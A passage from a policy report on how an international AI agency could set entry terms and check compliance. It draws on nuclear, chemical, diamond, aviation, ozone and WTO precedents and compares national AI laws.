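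In exchange, Article IV gives members a right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits those that can share it to do so. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Members have obtained the technology more easily than disarmament, because a supplier can deliver a reactor on an agreed date, while Article VI has no deadline. The world's arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, but in 2022 Russia stopped American inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). That treaty expired in February 2026.

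Many governments could also hope that if they joined and renounced the bomb, their neighbours would do the same. This reason for joining had little to do with either article.

The nuclear powers had rejected a more equal arrangement twenty years earlier. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work and the Americans would give up their bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb spreading. On that view, the United States and China would have to see restraint on AI as in their own interest before they could ask other states to renounce the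 technology.

### South Africa and Ukraine

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had six bombs and was working on a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme. Engineers dismantled the bombs, and the country joined the NPT in July 1991. De Klerk kept the bombs secret until March 1993. IAEA inspectors compared the remaining uranium with production records and found no sign that any was missing.

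South Africa then regained the seat on the IAEA's board that it had lost in 1977, and in 1995 it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The end of apartheid probably did more than the treaty to make this possible. De Klerk had decided to disarm before joining the treaty, as the Cuban and Soviet threat in southern Africa faded. The treaty therefore did little to constrain South Africa, but it gave a distrusted government a way to prove that it had disarmed.

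Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads when the Soviet Union collapsed, although Russia kept the launch codes. Its parliament held out for compensation and security guarantees. Under a January 1994 deal, Russia would supply 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for Ukrainian power stations within ten months, and Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia in the same period. The United States helped pay for the dismantling. Because the exchange happened in stages, either side could stop if the other did.

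Ukraine joined the NPT in December 1994. On the same day, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum, promising to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. The last nuclear warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The memorandum contained no duty to defend Ukraine, and Russia could veto any action by the UN Security Council.

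An AI agency could copy the staged exchange by releasing chips in instalments as a state shut down a banned project. It would find it much harder to make credible promises about how members would treat a state that had renounced advanced AI. For example, cooperative outsiders would have little means of enforcing Forethought's offer not to use AI to violate their sovereignty.

### The same ban for everyone

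The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to give up chemical weapons and destroy any it has, with no exception for the United States and Russia, which had the largest stockpiles. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles in July 2023. Members also get help with peaceful chemistry, which Wasil and colleagues list among the convention's incentives for joining.

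India had long rejected the NPT as discriminatory, but it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1996, declared a stockpile the following year and had destroyed it by 2009. The convention was easier for India to accept because it treated all members equally. That was probably not the only reason India joined, since chemical weapons mattered much less to it than nuclear ones, and a country with a nuclear deterrent could do without them.

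A ban that applies equally to every member can still fail without inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention is such a ban, but it has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining.

An AI agreement that let the United States and China keep training frontier models while everyone else stopped would follow the NPT. The draft by Scher and colleagues is closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention on training, since its limit also binds the two leading powers, although it gives them control of the council. An equal limit would be harder to agree on because the two states that any agreement needs would have to give up the most.

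### The exception for India

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Because of the NPT's 1967 cut-off, India could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons. After the group tightened its rules in 1992, India could buy almost no foreign reactors or fuel.

President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a way round this on 18 July 2005. The United States would seek to open civil nuclear trade to India, and India would keep its weapons but make several pledges:

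- It would separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards.
- It would adopt an Additional Protocol for its civilian facilities.
- It would continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and support negotiations on a treaty to end production of material for bombs.
- It would not sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that lacked it, and would bring its export controls into line with international guidelines.

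The US-India nuclear deal took three years to complete. Congress changed American law in 2006. That year India named 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, as civilian. The IAEA's board approved a safeguards agreement in August 2008. On 6 September the 45 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed by consensus to exempt India from the rule that buyers must accept inspection of all their nuclear material. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had wanted tougher terms, including an end to trade if India tested another weapon, but the final text provided only for consultations.

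India later joined three other export-control groups: the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods in 2017, and the Australia Group on chemical and biological exports in 2018. It applied to the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016 but has still not been admitted, mainly because China opposes its membership.

### A holdout brought inside, or a reward for refusing

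Supporters of the waiver argued that India was never going to disarm, so partial inspections were better than none. Six of the 14 civilian reactors were already under safeguards or due to be, because foreign suppliers required it. The gain was the other eight, which India had built itself and had no obligation to open to inspectors.

The remaining pledges changed less because they continued policies India already had. It had not tested a weapon since 1998, and it had passed a stricter export-control law weeks before the 2005 announcement. India's membership of the three export-control groups shows that other governments accepted it as a responsible exporter, but does not show that the waiver made it one.

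Critics of the US-India nuclear deal objected most that it left eight power reactors outside safeguards and did not require India to stop making material for bombs. India was short of uranium in 2008, and once it could import fuel for civilian reactors, it could save its own uranium for military use. How much it has used this way is secret. An AI agency would face the same difficulty if it sold chips to a holdout for inspected civilian data centres, because the holdout could move its own chips into military ones.

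Critics also expected other countries to demand the same treatment. Pakistan did, and the United States refused. China had joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, and the group's rules barred new reactor sales to Pakistan. After the waiver, China built two more reactors at Chashma and two large ones near Karachi anyway, and all four now operate. Work on another at Chashma began in late 2024. China claimed that an agreement older than its membership covered the Chashma sales, but many other members doubted this.

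The reactor sales are only moderate evidence against the waiver. China had been building reactors in Pakistan since the 1990s and might well have continued without it, and the Pakistani plants are under IAEA safeguards. But the United States had just persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to make an exception for its partner India, so it was in a weak position to object when China made one for Pakistan. No state has left the NPT to seek India's terms, which would have been the clearest sign that the deal had made refusal attractive.

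The group could have limited the damage by writing general criteria instead of exempting only India. For example, any state outside the NPT might have qualified by ending production of bomb material. Pakistan would then have known how to qualify, and India would have had to stop its own production. India might have rejected those terms.

### The US–Saudi agreement

Saudi Arabia belongs to the NPT but has refused stricter conditions that the United States usually seeks from buyers of its nuclear technology. The two countries signed a nuclear cooperation agreement and a separate safeguards agreement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The deal does not require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol. The United Arab Emirates gave up uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of nuclear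 waste, which can both produce material for a bomb, in its 2009 deal with the United States, but Saudi Arabia did not have to, as The Straits Times' *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* notes.

The bilateral safeguards appear to cover only sites where the two countries work together, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). A plant that Saudi Arabia built with another partner could fall outside them, though ordinary IAEA safeguards would still apply. The agreement could also allow uranium enrichment up to 20 percent, but a two-year study would first examine whether enrichment made commercial sense. If the study found that it did not, Saudi Arabia could still pursue enrichment alone or with another country after ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Davenport's *Trump Adds Conditions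 to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026).

As of 3 December 2026, the agreement had not taken effect. It will after 14 December unless both houses of Congress vote to stop it, and President Trump could veto their resolution. The Senate could vote within days, and congressional aides expected a close result, according to WPXI's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*. Trump has also insisted that Saudi Arabia recognize Israel first, which the text does not require. The Saudi government has long said it would do that only if Israel accepted a clear path to a Palestinian state. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expects the agreement to take effect in December but warns that the new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, could make it difficult to carry out.

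Secretary of State Marco Rubio defends the deal as a way to stop Saudi Arabia building its nuclear programme with China or Russia. Rafael Grossi of the IAEA has called the deal's inspection provisions satisfactory. Critics say Saudi Arabia is a poor candidate for weaker terms because its leaders have threatened to build nuclear weapons if Iran does.

Rubio's argument shows how competition between suppliers weakens entry conditions. The UAE accepted stricter terms in 2009, and its agreement lets it ask for new ones if the United States gives a neighbour a better deal. If an AI agency relaxed its rules for one important chip buyer, it could expect similar requests from members that had already accepted those rules.

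### Three kinds of AI renunciation

An AI agency could ask states to give up training AI models above a compute limit, certain kinds of research, or the open release of model weights. Each promise would burden different people and need different inspections.

Training is the easiest to check, because large runs need many chips. But a fixed compute limit becomes less useful over time. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Lennart Finke of ETH Zurich points out that better data and algorithms would continue to improve models under a cap. If researchers cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would fit under a limit of 10²⁴ in just over two years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise argues that more and more of the world's existing hardware would become capable of dangerous work.

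The agency would have to lower the limit to keep up, so a state could end up renouncing more than it had agreed to, whereas the renunciation required by the NPT has not changed since 1968. Under the treaty draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, the agency's director-general could change the limit immediately in an emergency, and a majority of the council could make the change last.

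Banning research would slow algorithmic progress, but inspectors would struggle to detect violations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The two MIRI treaty drafts require declarations only above 16 H100s, so a laboratory could do much of this work on chips it need not declare.

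Other features of AI research would help inspectors. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers eventually need more chips to test them. Scher also estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, few enough for an agency to interview many of them. He lists 28 ways of checking, including rewards for whistleblowers, international search warrants and resident auditors. He informally guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. The remaining research might include the best-hidden projects.

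Open release means publishing a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. Neither MIRI draft has an article that specifically bans it, although both cap further training on older models at 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen H100s, which an owner could keep undeclared, would reach that cap in about ten weeks. A ban would be easy to monitor because published models are easy to find, but nobody could undo a violation.

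### What a state without frontier developers loses

A country without frontier developers that renounces a technology mostly gives up the option to start later, but each type of renunciation could also have more immediate drawbacks. A compute limit might stop its data centres renting capacity to foreign laboratories. A research ban could affect its universities, because the If Anyone Builds It draft would forbid teaching and publishing banned research as well as doing it.

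Giving up open release could harm such a country more than either. Companies and hospitals there can now run open models on their own computers, without paying a foreign developer for each use or sending it their data. If leading developers stopped publishing weights, those users would depend on access that a foreign company or government could cut off.

Access to models is an obvious form of compensation, but the If Anyone Builds It draft gives members no right to it. They could use a model that someone else had trained only if the owner agreed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how a joint project could let users connect to its own servers or transfer the model to a licensed organization in each participating state. A local copy would be harder to switch off, but each copy would make theft of the weights more likely. An agency might offer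 remote access at first and local copies only to states with secure data centres.

Compute is more flexible than access to a single model, since recipients can choose what to run on it. The same proposal would let a joint project sell or transfer its chips to licensed organizations after using them for training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cautions that extra compute also requires people who can use it. A country without enough engineers might gain more from working with a body that develops applications with local businesses and governments, like the one proposed in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023).

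States could also receive a share of revenue. In the earlier example under Forethought's plan, a country of 50 million people would hold about 0.06 percent of the shares. If the project made $500 billion in profit a year, the country would receive $300 million, or $6 per person, which would be welcome but would hardly replace an AI industry. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* cites influence over how AI develops as another reason for otherwise sidelined states to join, though the value of that influence would depend on their votes.

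Scholefield and colleagues report a suggestion that benefit sharing could appeal to leading AI states that want a larger share of the global market. Their companies would gain customers in the countries that had agreed not to compete with them. Those countries might reasonably see this as dependence and ask for guaranteed access before they signed. Under Miotti's draft treaty, states would promise only to work in good faith towards sharing the benefits, which is about as firm as the nuclear powers' promise to disarm.

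### Harder to define and easier to undo

Founders of an AI agency would have trouble defining what a state was giving up. The Chemical Weapons Convention can ban chemicals by purpose, so a factory may make chlorine to clean water but not to gas soldiers. Purpose is harder to use for AI because training a medical model and training a dangerous general model can involve the same chips and much of the same code. The draft treaties use size because it is easier to measure, although this would ban some harmless large models and allow some dangerous small ones. Restricted research is even harder to define, and under the MIRI drafts officials would keep revising what counts as restricted after states had joined.

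A state could also quickly reverse a decision to give up large training runs. South Africa closed its weapons-grade enrichment plant, and inspectors would notice if it tried to take back the enriched uranium it kept. But a government that renounced large training runs would probably keep its chips for permitted work, and with enough of them it could break the limit within a day. Finke reports that one developer built a frontier facility in around four months, so even a state with no large data centre could catch up fast.

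He recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, close to the NPT's three, so that members could leave in time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. The year's notice in the MIRI drafts would give the remaining members more warning, but it would make joining riskier for a government that fears falling behind.

Evasion would also be easier. A company could train a banned model on rented computers abroad, and an employee could carry the weights out on a storage device. South Africa could show inspectors the uranium from its bombs, but a developer that claimed to have deleted a model could not prove that no copy survived. Scher expects AI systems to do much of the research in future, and they are easier to copy and harder to detect than human scientists, though he adds that governments could monitor them with fewer legal objections.

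Finke's answer to this uncertainty is a renunciation for a fixed period, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for safely resuming development. The NPT is a precedent, as it originally ran for 25 years before its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. A state might accept a ten-year limit on training when it would refuse a permanent one. However, companies that expected the limit to expire could spend the decade preparing for a race, and a country that had given up its developers would start far behind.

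## National law, safety standards and help to meet them

Since private companies build most frontier models, a state could keep its promises to an AI agency only through laws that bind those companies. Some international organizations ask for such laws before admitting a state, and others ask afterwards. The timing affects how many states pass these laws but does not always affect enforcement.

### Diamond laws before a deadline

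The Kimberley Process is a certification scheme that governments, the diamond industry and campaigners created to stop rebel groups from funding wars with rough diamonds. The scheme, which began on 1 January 2003, requires participants to ship rough diamonds in tamper-resistant containers with a certificate. Its text, reprinted in British legislation as *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008), also requires them to pass any laws needed to enforce the scheme and to maintain "dissuasive and proportional penalties". Participants may legally trade rough diamonds only with one another (AWDC, *The Kimberley Process*), so a diamond-trading country without such a law risked losing most of its customers.

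Many governments were not ready in January, so the Kimberley Process participants gave them until 31 May to submit their documents. A committee of officials, campaigners and industry representatives then read the submissions. On 31 July the chair published a list of 40 participants, counting the European Community as one (Rapaport News, *New List of Kimberley Process Member Countries*, 2003). Global Witness, a campaign group on the committee, counted 24 interested countries that had not passed the required laws, while the trade press counted 23. Participants had to stop trading with these countries after 31 August. Another six countries, including Brazil and Malaysia, had qualified by the end of October, according to the official report attached to Kumalo's *Letter dated 9 December 2003 from the Permanent Representative of South Africa* (2003).

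The deadline produced laws quickly, but the committee checked only what was on paper. The Republic of Congo qualified because it had passed regulations. It mined about 50,000 carats a year and exported between four and five million, according to Africa Confidential's *Caught out* (2004). A review mission visited in mid-2004, with the government's consent, and concluded that smugglers had brought in nearly all the exported diamonds from neighbouring countries. The chair removed Congo from the scheme on 9 July. Comparing production with exports would have exposed the problem, but the scheme did not collect trade statistics until after it had started.

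After its removal, Congo could no longer trade legally with participants, but its exports continued. Global Witness (2005) found that Lebanese customs had recorded $156 million of rough diamonds from Congo. Lebanon had been on the 2003 list but was outside the scheme by then, and countries outside it may legally trade with each other. Congo returned in 2007.

An AI agency that read only an applicant's statutes could make the same mistake as the diamond committee. It could reduce this risk with little effort by asking the applicant's regulator for the file of a past inspection, or by watching the regulator carry one out. A regulator that had never inspected a data centre would have no such file, however good the law was.

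### Chemical weapons laws after entry

A state can join the Chemical Weapons Convention before passing the laws needed to carry it out. Article VII requires every party to ban the activities the convention prohibits, punish people and companies that break the ban, and set up a national authority to deal with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The article contains no deadline. In 2003 the members set a deadline of November 2005, which many missed.

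By 31 July 2025, 130 of the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention (67 percent) had reported laws covering all the basic measures, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Another 36 had laws covering some of them, and 27 had reported no law. The number with full legislation has grown by about two a year since 2013, when it was 107. At that rate, the remaining 63 would take more than 30 years. All 23 parties in Eastern Europe have full legislation, compared with 25 of the 52 in Africa.

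These figures come from governments' own reports, some of which are less complete than in earlier years. They also don't show how far a law restricts the inspection powers in the convention. The United States counts as having full legislation, but its 1998 implementing act lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. An AI agency would need to review the exceptions in national laws as carefully as the duties they impose.

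The slow progress has probably done less harm than one would expect from the numbers. The United States, China, India, Japan, Germany, Russia and Brazil all report full legislation, so the gaps are mostly in countries with small chemical industries. Similar gaps in AI law would be more worrying, because a country without such a law could fill a warehouse with imported chips, or rent a data centre to a foreign laboratory, much faster than it could build a chemical industry.

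National law also lags when the rules change. In 2019 OPCW members added chemicals to the most strictly controlled list, and the change took effect for every party on 7 June 2020. Five years later, 82 parties had put it into national law or had laws that adjusted automatically. Another 12 were working on it, and the other 99 had either not acted or not told the OPCW. If an AI agency lowered its compute limit every year or two, most of its members could still be enforcing an old limit.

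### Working controls as an entry test

Groups that coordinate export controls ask for more than a statute before they admit a state. The Wassenaar Arrangement considers whether an applicant makes or exports arms or dual-use goods, whether it uses the group's control lists, and whether its controls work in practice. India revised its national list to match the group's lists in 2017, a few months before it joined. The group has only about 40 members, partly because it has little interest in admitting states that don't make or export such goods.

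An AI agency that supplied chips would need a similar test, since outsiders could get chips through a member that could not stop its companies reselling them. But a state with good controls when it joins may not cooperate later. Wasil and colleagues note that Russia, a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, has been accused of blocking updates to the arrangement's export control lists, which need every member's agreement.

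### Aviation's safety ratings

Almost any state can join the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets global aviation standards. A UN member only has to notify the United States government, which keeps the 1944 founding convention. ICAO has audited its members' safety regulators since 1999, but it cannot ground an airline. Under the convention, states have to recognize one another's certificates for aircraft and crews only if the issuing state's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards. The penalty for a poor audit therefore comes from other governments. In 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights after ICAO auditors found problems in Thailand.

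The United States also runs its own ratings, which Trager and colleagues' plan for certifying AI regulation resembles. After a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began rating foreign regulators against ICAO's standards. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* lists eight elements that it assesses:

- aviation legislation
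- operating regulations
- the structure and functions of the regulator
- qualified technical staff
- technical guidance and tools
- licensing and approval
- surveillance
- the resolution of safety concerns

A country in Category 1 meets the standards. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer surveillance, but cannot add new ones.

India received the FAA's Category 1 aviation safety rating in 1997. In 2009 the FAA warned that India's aviation regulator was badly understaffed and that the country might lose the rating. The cabinet promised to recruit more than 500 people and India passed the next audit, but the regulator's performance then declined again, according to AviTrader's *FAA restores India's Category 1 aviation safety rating* (2015). On 31 January 2014, after two audits the previous autumn and winter, the FAA moved India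 to Category 2, as a minister confirmed in the Rajya Sabha's *Written Answers to Unstarred Questions* (2014). The downgrade prevented Air India and Jet Airways from expanding to new American cities.

India then hired flight inspectors and trained them on the aircraft that its airlines flew. When the FAA reassessed the country, it raised 12 further points, which India's Ministry of Civil Aviation said the regulator had dealt with by the end of March 2015. The FAA restored India's Category 1 rating on 8 April, a little over 14 months after the downgrade (U.S. Department of Transportation, *U.S. Transportation Secretary Foxx Announces Improved Aviation Safety Rating for India*, 2015). An aviation consultant quoted by Business Standard doubted that the improvement would last unless a technical professional ran the regulator, but the FAA audited India again in 2021 and left the rating unchanged.

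India made a promise after the 2009 warning, but it hired inspectors only after the 2014 downgrade. It had an aviation law throughout but lacked the people to apply it, which a check of its statutes alone would have missed. As with nuclear export conditions, the rating influenced India only because India wanted something from abroad, which was more air routes to the United States.

AI regulators could be assessed against a similar list. Six small Caribbean states share one civil aviation authority, and states with a few data centres each could likewise share an AI regulator. Sharing does not guarantee quality, since the Caribbean authority was in Category 2 in the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025). States would also find a rating run by one country harder to accept in AI than in aviation. ICAO audits the United States too, but only the US government controls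 the FAA's list, and China would not let an American agency grade its AI regulator.

### Paying for compliance

Some states cannot meet a standard on time. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals gave such states more time and money. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got about ten extra years to meet the early targets. Rich countries had to stop making CFCs, the best-known group, by 1996 and poorer countries by 2010, with small exceptions. In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. Donors and recipients have seven seats each on its committee, and neither side can outvote the other.

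Donors to the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund agreed to a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026, and the fund has approved more than $4 billion in projects since it began. Every UN member has joined the protocol, and the world has phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. China and India had both pressed for the fund, and they joined the protocol after its creation, China in 1991 and India in 1992. But the protocol also restricts trade in the chemicals with non-members, and industry found affordable substitutes, so the fund is not the only reason for these results.

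Paying for AI regulators might be cheap. If a regulator with 50 staff cost $5 million a year, 60 of them would cost $300 million, slightly less than donors now give the Multilateral Fund each year. Compensating countries for the AI industries they agreed not to build would cost far more.

Other organizations mainly offer expertise. The IAEA supplies model nuclear laws and reviews drafts. Its Technical Cooperation Fund, which has recently asked members for a little under €100 million a year, mostly pays for things like cancer treatment and crop research. In the year to July 2025 the OPCW commented on laws and drafts from six states and arranged for officials in some countries to advise those in others. It also hosted four decision-makers from one country to persuade them that a pending bill mattered. The number of states with full legislation rose by two a year while this help was available,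 so advice alone has not been enough to speed up legislation.

In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI, with a target of $3 billion, to pay for skills, data and computing power in developing countries. The fund would help these countries use AI, but it would not necessarily give them officials who could inspect a data centre.

Rich countries would need such officials too. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, used public information to compare the readiness of 24 countries. Most had created institutions but were weaker on technical evaluation and on checking compliance. At most seven (fewer than 30 percent) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents. The report did not test whether the arrangements worked, and it excluded military AI.

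### Unwilling or unable?

Whether help works depends on why states fail to comply. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states usually break treaties because the rules are unclear, they lack the capacity, or change takes time, so advice and money do more than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in 1996 that compliance looks easy because most treaties require little. They argued that an agreement that requires burdensome changes needs penalties.

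People have blamed both a lack of capacity and official corruption for Congo's failure to follow the Kimberley Process's rules on the diamond trade. Hansard (2004) records that a British minister supported Congo's removal from the scheme and told parliament that Britain would consider any request for technical help. But investigators had found that Congolese officials were trafficking the diamonds themselves, according to an Associated Press report on the Global Policy Forum website, and training customs officers would not have stopped that.

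The phase-out of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, also shows that money is sometimes enough to secure compliance and sometimes has to be backed by detection and enforcement. Russia missed the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production, citing economic collapse, and stopped in 2000 after donors paid about $26 million to close its factories. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China, although the Multilateral Fund had already paid China to phase it out. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

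The OPCW's explanation for missing laws does not fully fit either theory. Only a few countries report lacking the expertise to write one. More often the bill has low priority, an election brings in ministers who have never heard of it, or the official who knew about it leaves. Of the 27 states without a law, 25 have told the OPCW about a draft, and some drafts have been stuck for years. The problem is a lack of political attention, which a deadline can sometimes fix. The Kimberley Process gave diamond-trading countries a reason to pass their laws promptly, whereas a small country loses nothing by leaving its chemical weapons bill until next year.

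An AI agency could offer a state help before enforcing a deadline for compliance. Members could reasonably extend the deadline for a government that had accepted the help and recruited staff, and withhold chips from one that had ignored repeated offers. This would work for a middle-income country with two data centres, but not for the United States or China, which have the expertise to regulate AI and would be missing the deadline by choice.

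### What an AI law would contain

The OPCW's checklist of basic measures is a useful template for a national AI law. The law's definitions would need to match the treaty's, so that a company could not argue that its cluster was not a data centre. Chip owners, data centres and developers would have to report serious incidents and the facts that the state had to declare. Officials would need the power to enter a site, copy its logs and interview staff, and to bring international inspectors with them. If the treaty allowed 24 hours for access, as Scher and colleagues propose, a court that took a week to issue a warrant would put the state in breach.

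Penalties would have to be severe enough to hurt a company that can spend billions of dollars on a model. The law should also apply to citizens and companies that rent computers abroad. A regulator would need the legal power to stop a training run. It would also need technical staff, who would have a duty of confidentiality.

Several existing laws contain some of these parts.

| Law | Reporting duties | Inspection powers | Penalties | Who enforces it |
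|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the European Commission of models above 10²⁵ FLOP; report serious incidents | The Commission can demand documents and test models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission, through its AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | None | Up to $1 million per violation | The Attorney General; an emergency agency receives the reports |
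| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | File algorithms and assess security for services that could influence public opinion | Regulators can inspect; companies must explain training data and algorithms | Warnings, suspension of service, and fines under other laws | The Cyberspace Administration and other ministries |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Report risk measures for the largest models | The ministry can investigate on site | Up to 30 million won, about $20,000 | The Ministry of Science and ICT |

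New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adds a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. None of these laws requires companies to declare all their AI chips or gives foreign inspectors a right of entry. The EU comes closest on data centres, because its energy rules already require those with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy consumption. That would cover a cluster of roughly 400 H100s, but the reports would not show what the cluster was used for.

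The Chinese and EU rules both leave a gap that would matter especially to an agency concerned with training. The Chinese rules exclude systems that a company has not offered to the public, and the EU's duties fall on companies that put a model on the European market. A laboratory could therefore train a dangerous model for its own use and have few duties to regulators under either law. California goes somewhat further by requiring large developers to send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

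The thresholds also differ from those in the draft treaties. California's law applies to models above 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling proposed by Scher and colleagues, so the state could not use it to enforce their ban. Lawmakers could avoid repeated amendments by writing the law to apply whatever limit the agency currently sets, as some countries do with the convention's list of chemicals. But a foreign council could then change what counts as a crime at home without a vote in parliament, which some constitutions would not allow.

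California's law could not replace a federal one, because even a much stronger version would not give international inspectors access to a data centre in Texas. The United States would need an act of Congress. If the agency accepted a promise to pass one later, it would be relying on the same arrangement that has left a third of the Chemical Weapons Convention's members without full legislation.

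## How states negotiate entry to the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets the rules of trade among its 166 members, negotiates separate terms with each applicant and makes applicants change their laws before they join. Article XII of its founding agreement lets a state join "on terms to be agreed between it and the WTO", and gives the same right to a territory that runs its own trade policy, such as Taiwan. The article sets no limit on these terms. As Qin (2003) points out in *"WTO-Plus" Obligations and Their Implications for the WTO Legal System*, existing members are therefore legally free to ask for anything, including rules that bind no other member. Founders of an AI agency who could not agree on entry conditions might like this approach because it postpones the argument until someone applies.

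### From application to membership

When a government applies, the General Council, which includes all members, sets up a working party to negotiate with it. Any member may join the working party at any stage, according to The Indian Express' *How countries join the WTO*. The applicant submits a memorandum on its foreign trade regime, which describes its tariffs (taxes on imports), subsidies, licences, state-owned companies and trade laws. Members then send written questions about the memorandum. Where the applicant's laws conflict with WTO rules, it has to amend them or pass new ones.

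Meanwhile, interested members bargain with the applicant one at a time over access to its market. They ask it to set maximum tariffs on the goods they export and to open services such as banking or tourism to their companies. Thailand, for example, asked Ethiopia to lower its maximum tariffs on 261 products, including tuna, cassava starch, cane sugar and electronic circuits, as MGR Online's *ครม.ผ่านร่างพิธีสารว่าด้วยการเจรจาทวิภาคีด้านสินค้า-บริการไทยกับเอธิโอเปีย ให้ร่วมWTO* reported in June 2026. An applicant must offer every member the terms it gives to any one of them, so the lowest maximum tariff that any member negotiates on a product applies to all. If one member negotiates 10 percent and another 5 percent, every member gets 5 percent.

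WTO staff combine these deals into two schedules, one for goods and one for services. The working party writes a report that records the applicant's reforms and promises, and a protocol of accession makes the listed promises binding. The members then approve the whole package. Article XII requires only a two-thirds majority, but in practice members decide by consensus, so a single government can hold up an application. The United States held up Iran's for years, and Georgia did the same with Russia's. The applicant joins 30 days after it notifies the WTO that it has ratified the package.

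### Ten years or more

Thirty-eight members have joined this way since the WTO began in 1995. The latest were Comoros and Timor-Leste in August 2024, the first in eight years. *WTO accession and the Trade Facilitation Agreement* (Hassan and Ahmed, 2024) puts the average accession time at about 10.5 years from the creation of the working party. The Kyrgyz Republic took just under three years and Seychelles almost 20, according to a WTO brochure (2015).

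The average leaves out governments still waiting to join. There were 22 in October 2024, and they had been in the process for an average of 19.5 years. Zawya's *China Round Table looks at benefits of World Trade Organization (WTO) accession* still counted 22 in March 2026, eight of them African. Some of the delay comes from the applicants. Equatorial Guinea applied in 2007 but submitted its memorandum only in December 2022, according to the WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023). Uzbekistan applied in 1994, but its negotiations stopped for 15 years before resuming in 2020.

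Uzbekistan's recent accession talks show how much work an applicant has to do. The government answered more than 400 questions and submitted over 30 documents for two working party meetings in 2026, according to UZA's *JSTga aʼzo böliş* (2026). After the second meeting, in July, members sent over 150 more written questions. By October the government had finished its market access talks with 33 members, and members had agreed on the wording of nine of its commitments, according to UZA's *Jahon savdo tashkilotiga a’zolik jarayoni bo‘yicha muzokaralar davom etmoqda* (2026).

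Uzbekistan's negotiator said in July that he planned to finish negotiations by the end of 2026, according to Interfax's *МВФ подтвердил поддержку процесса вступления Узбекистана в ВТО* (2026). That looks unlikely, because the WTO (2026) reported in November that some legislation and the level of farm subsidies were still unsettled. WTO rules generally let developing countries give farmers trade-distorting support worth up to 10 percent of the value of production. Uzbekistan wants the full developing-country allowance, but China had to accept 8.5 percent when it joined.

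Ethiopia, which applied in 2003, had signed 11 of its 17 market-access agreements by November, according to the WTO (2026). Its trade minister, Yasmin Wohabrebbi Saeed, described membership as a "legally binding anchor for our reforms" that would guard against policy reversal. An applicant may welcome strict terms because they would make it harder for a later government to undo reforms promised to other countries.

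### China's special terms

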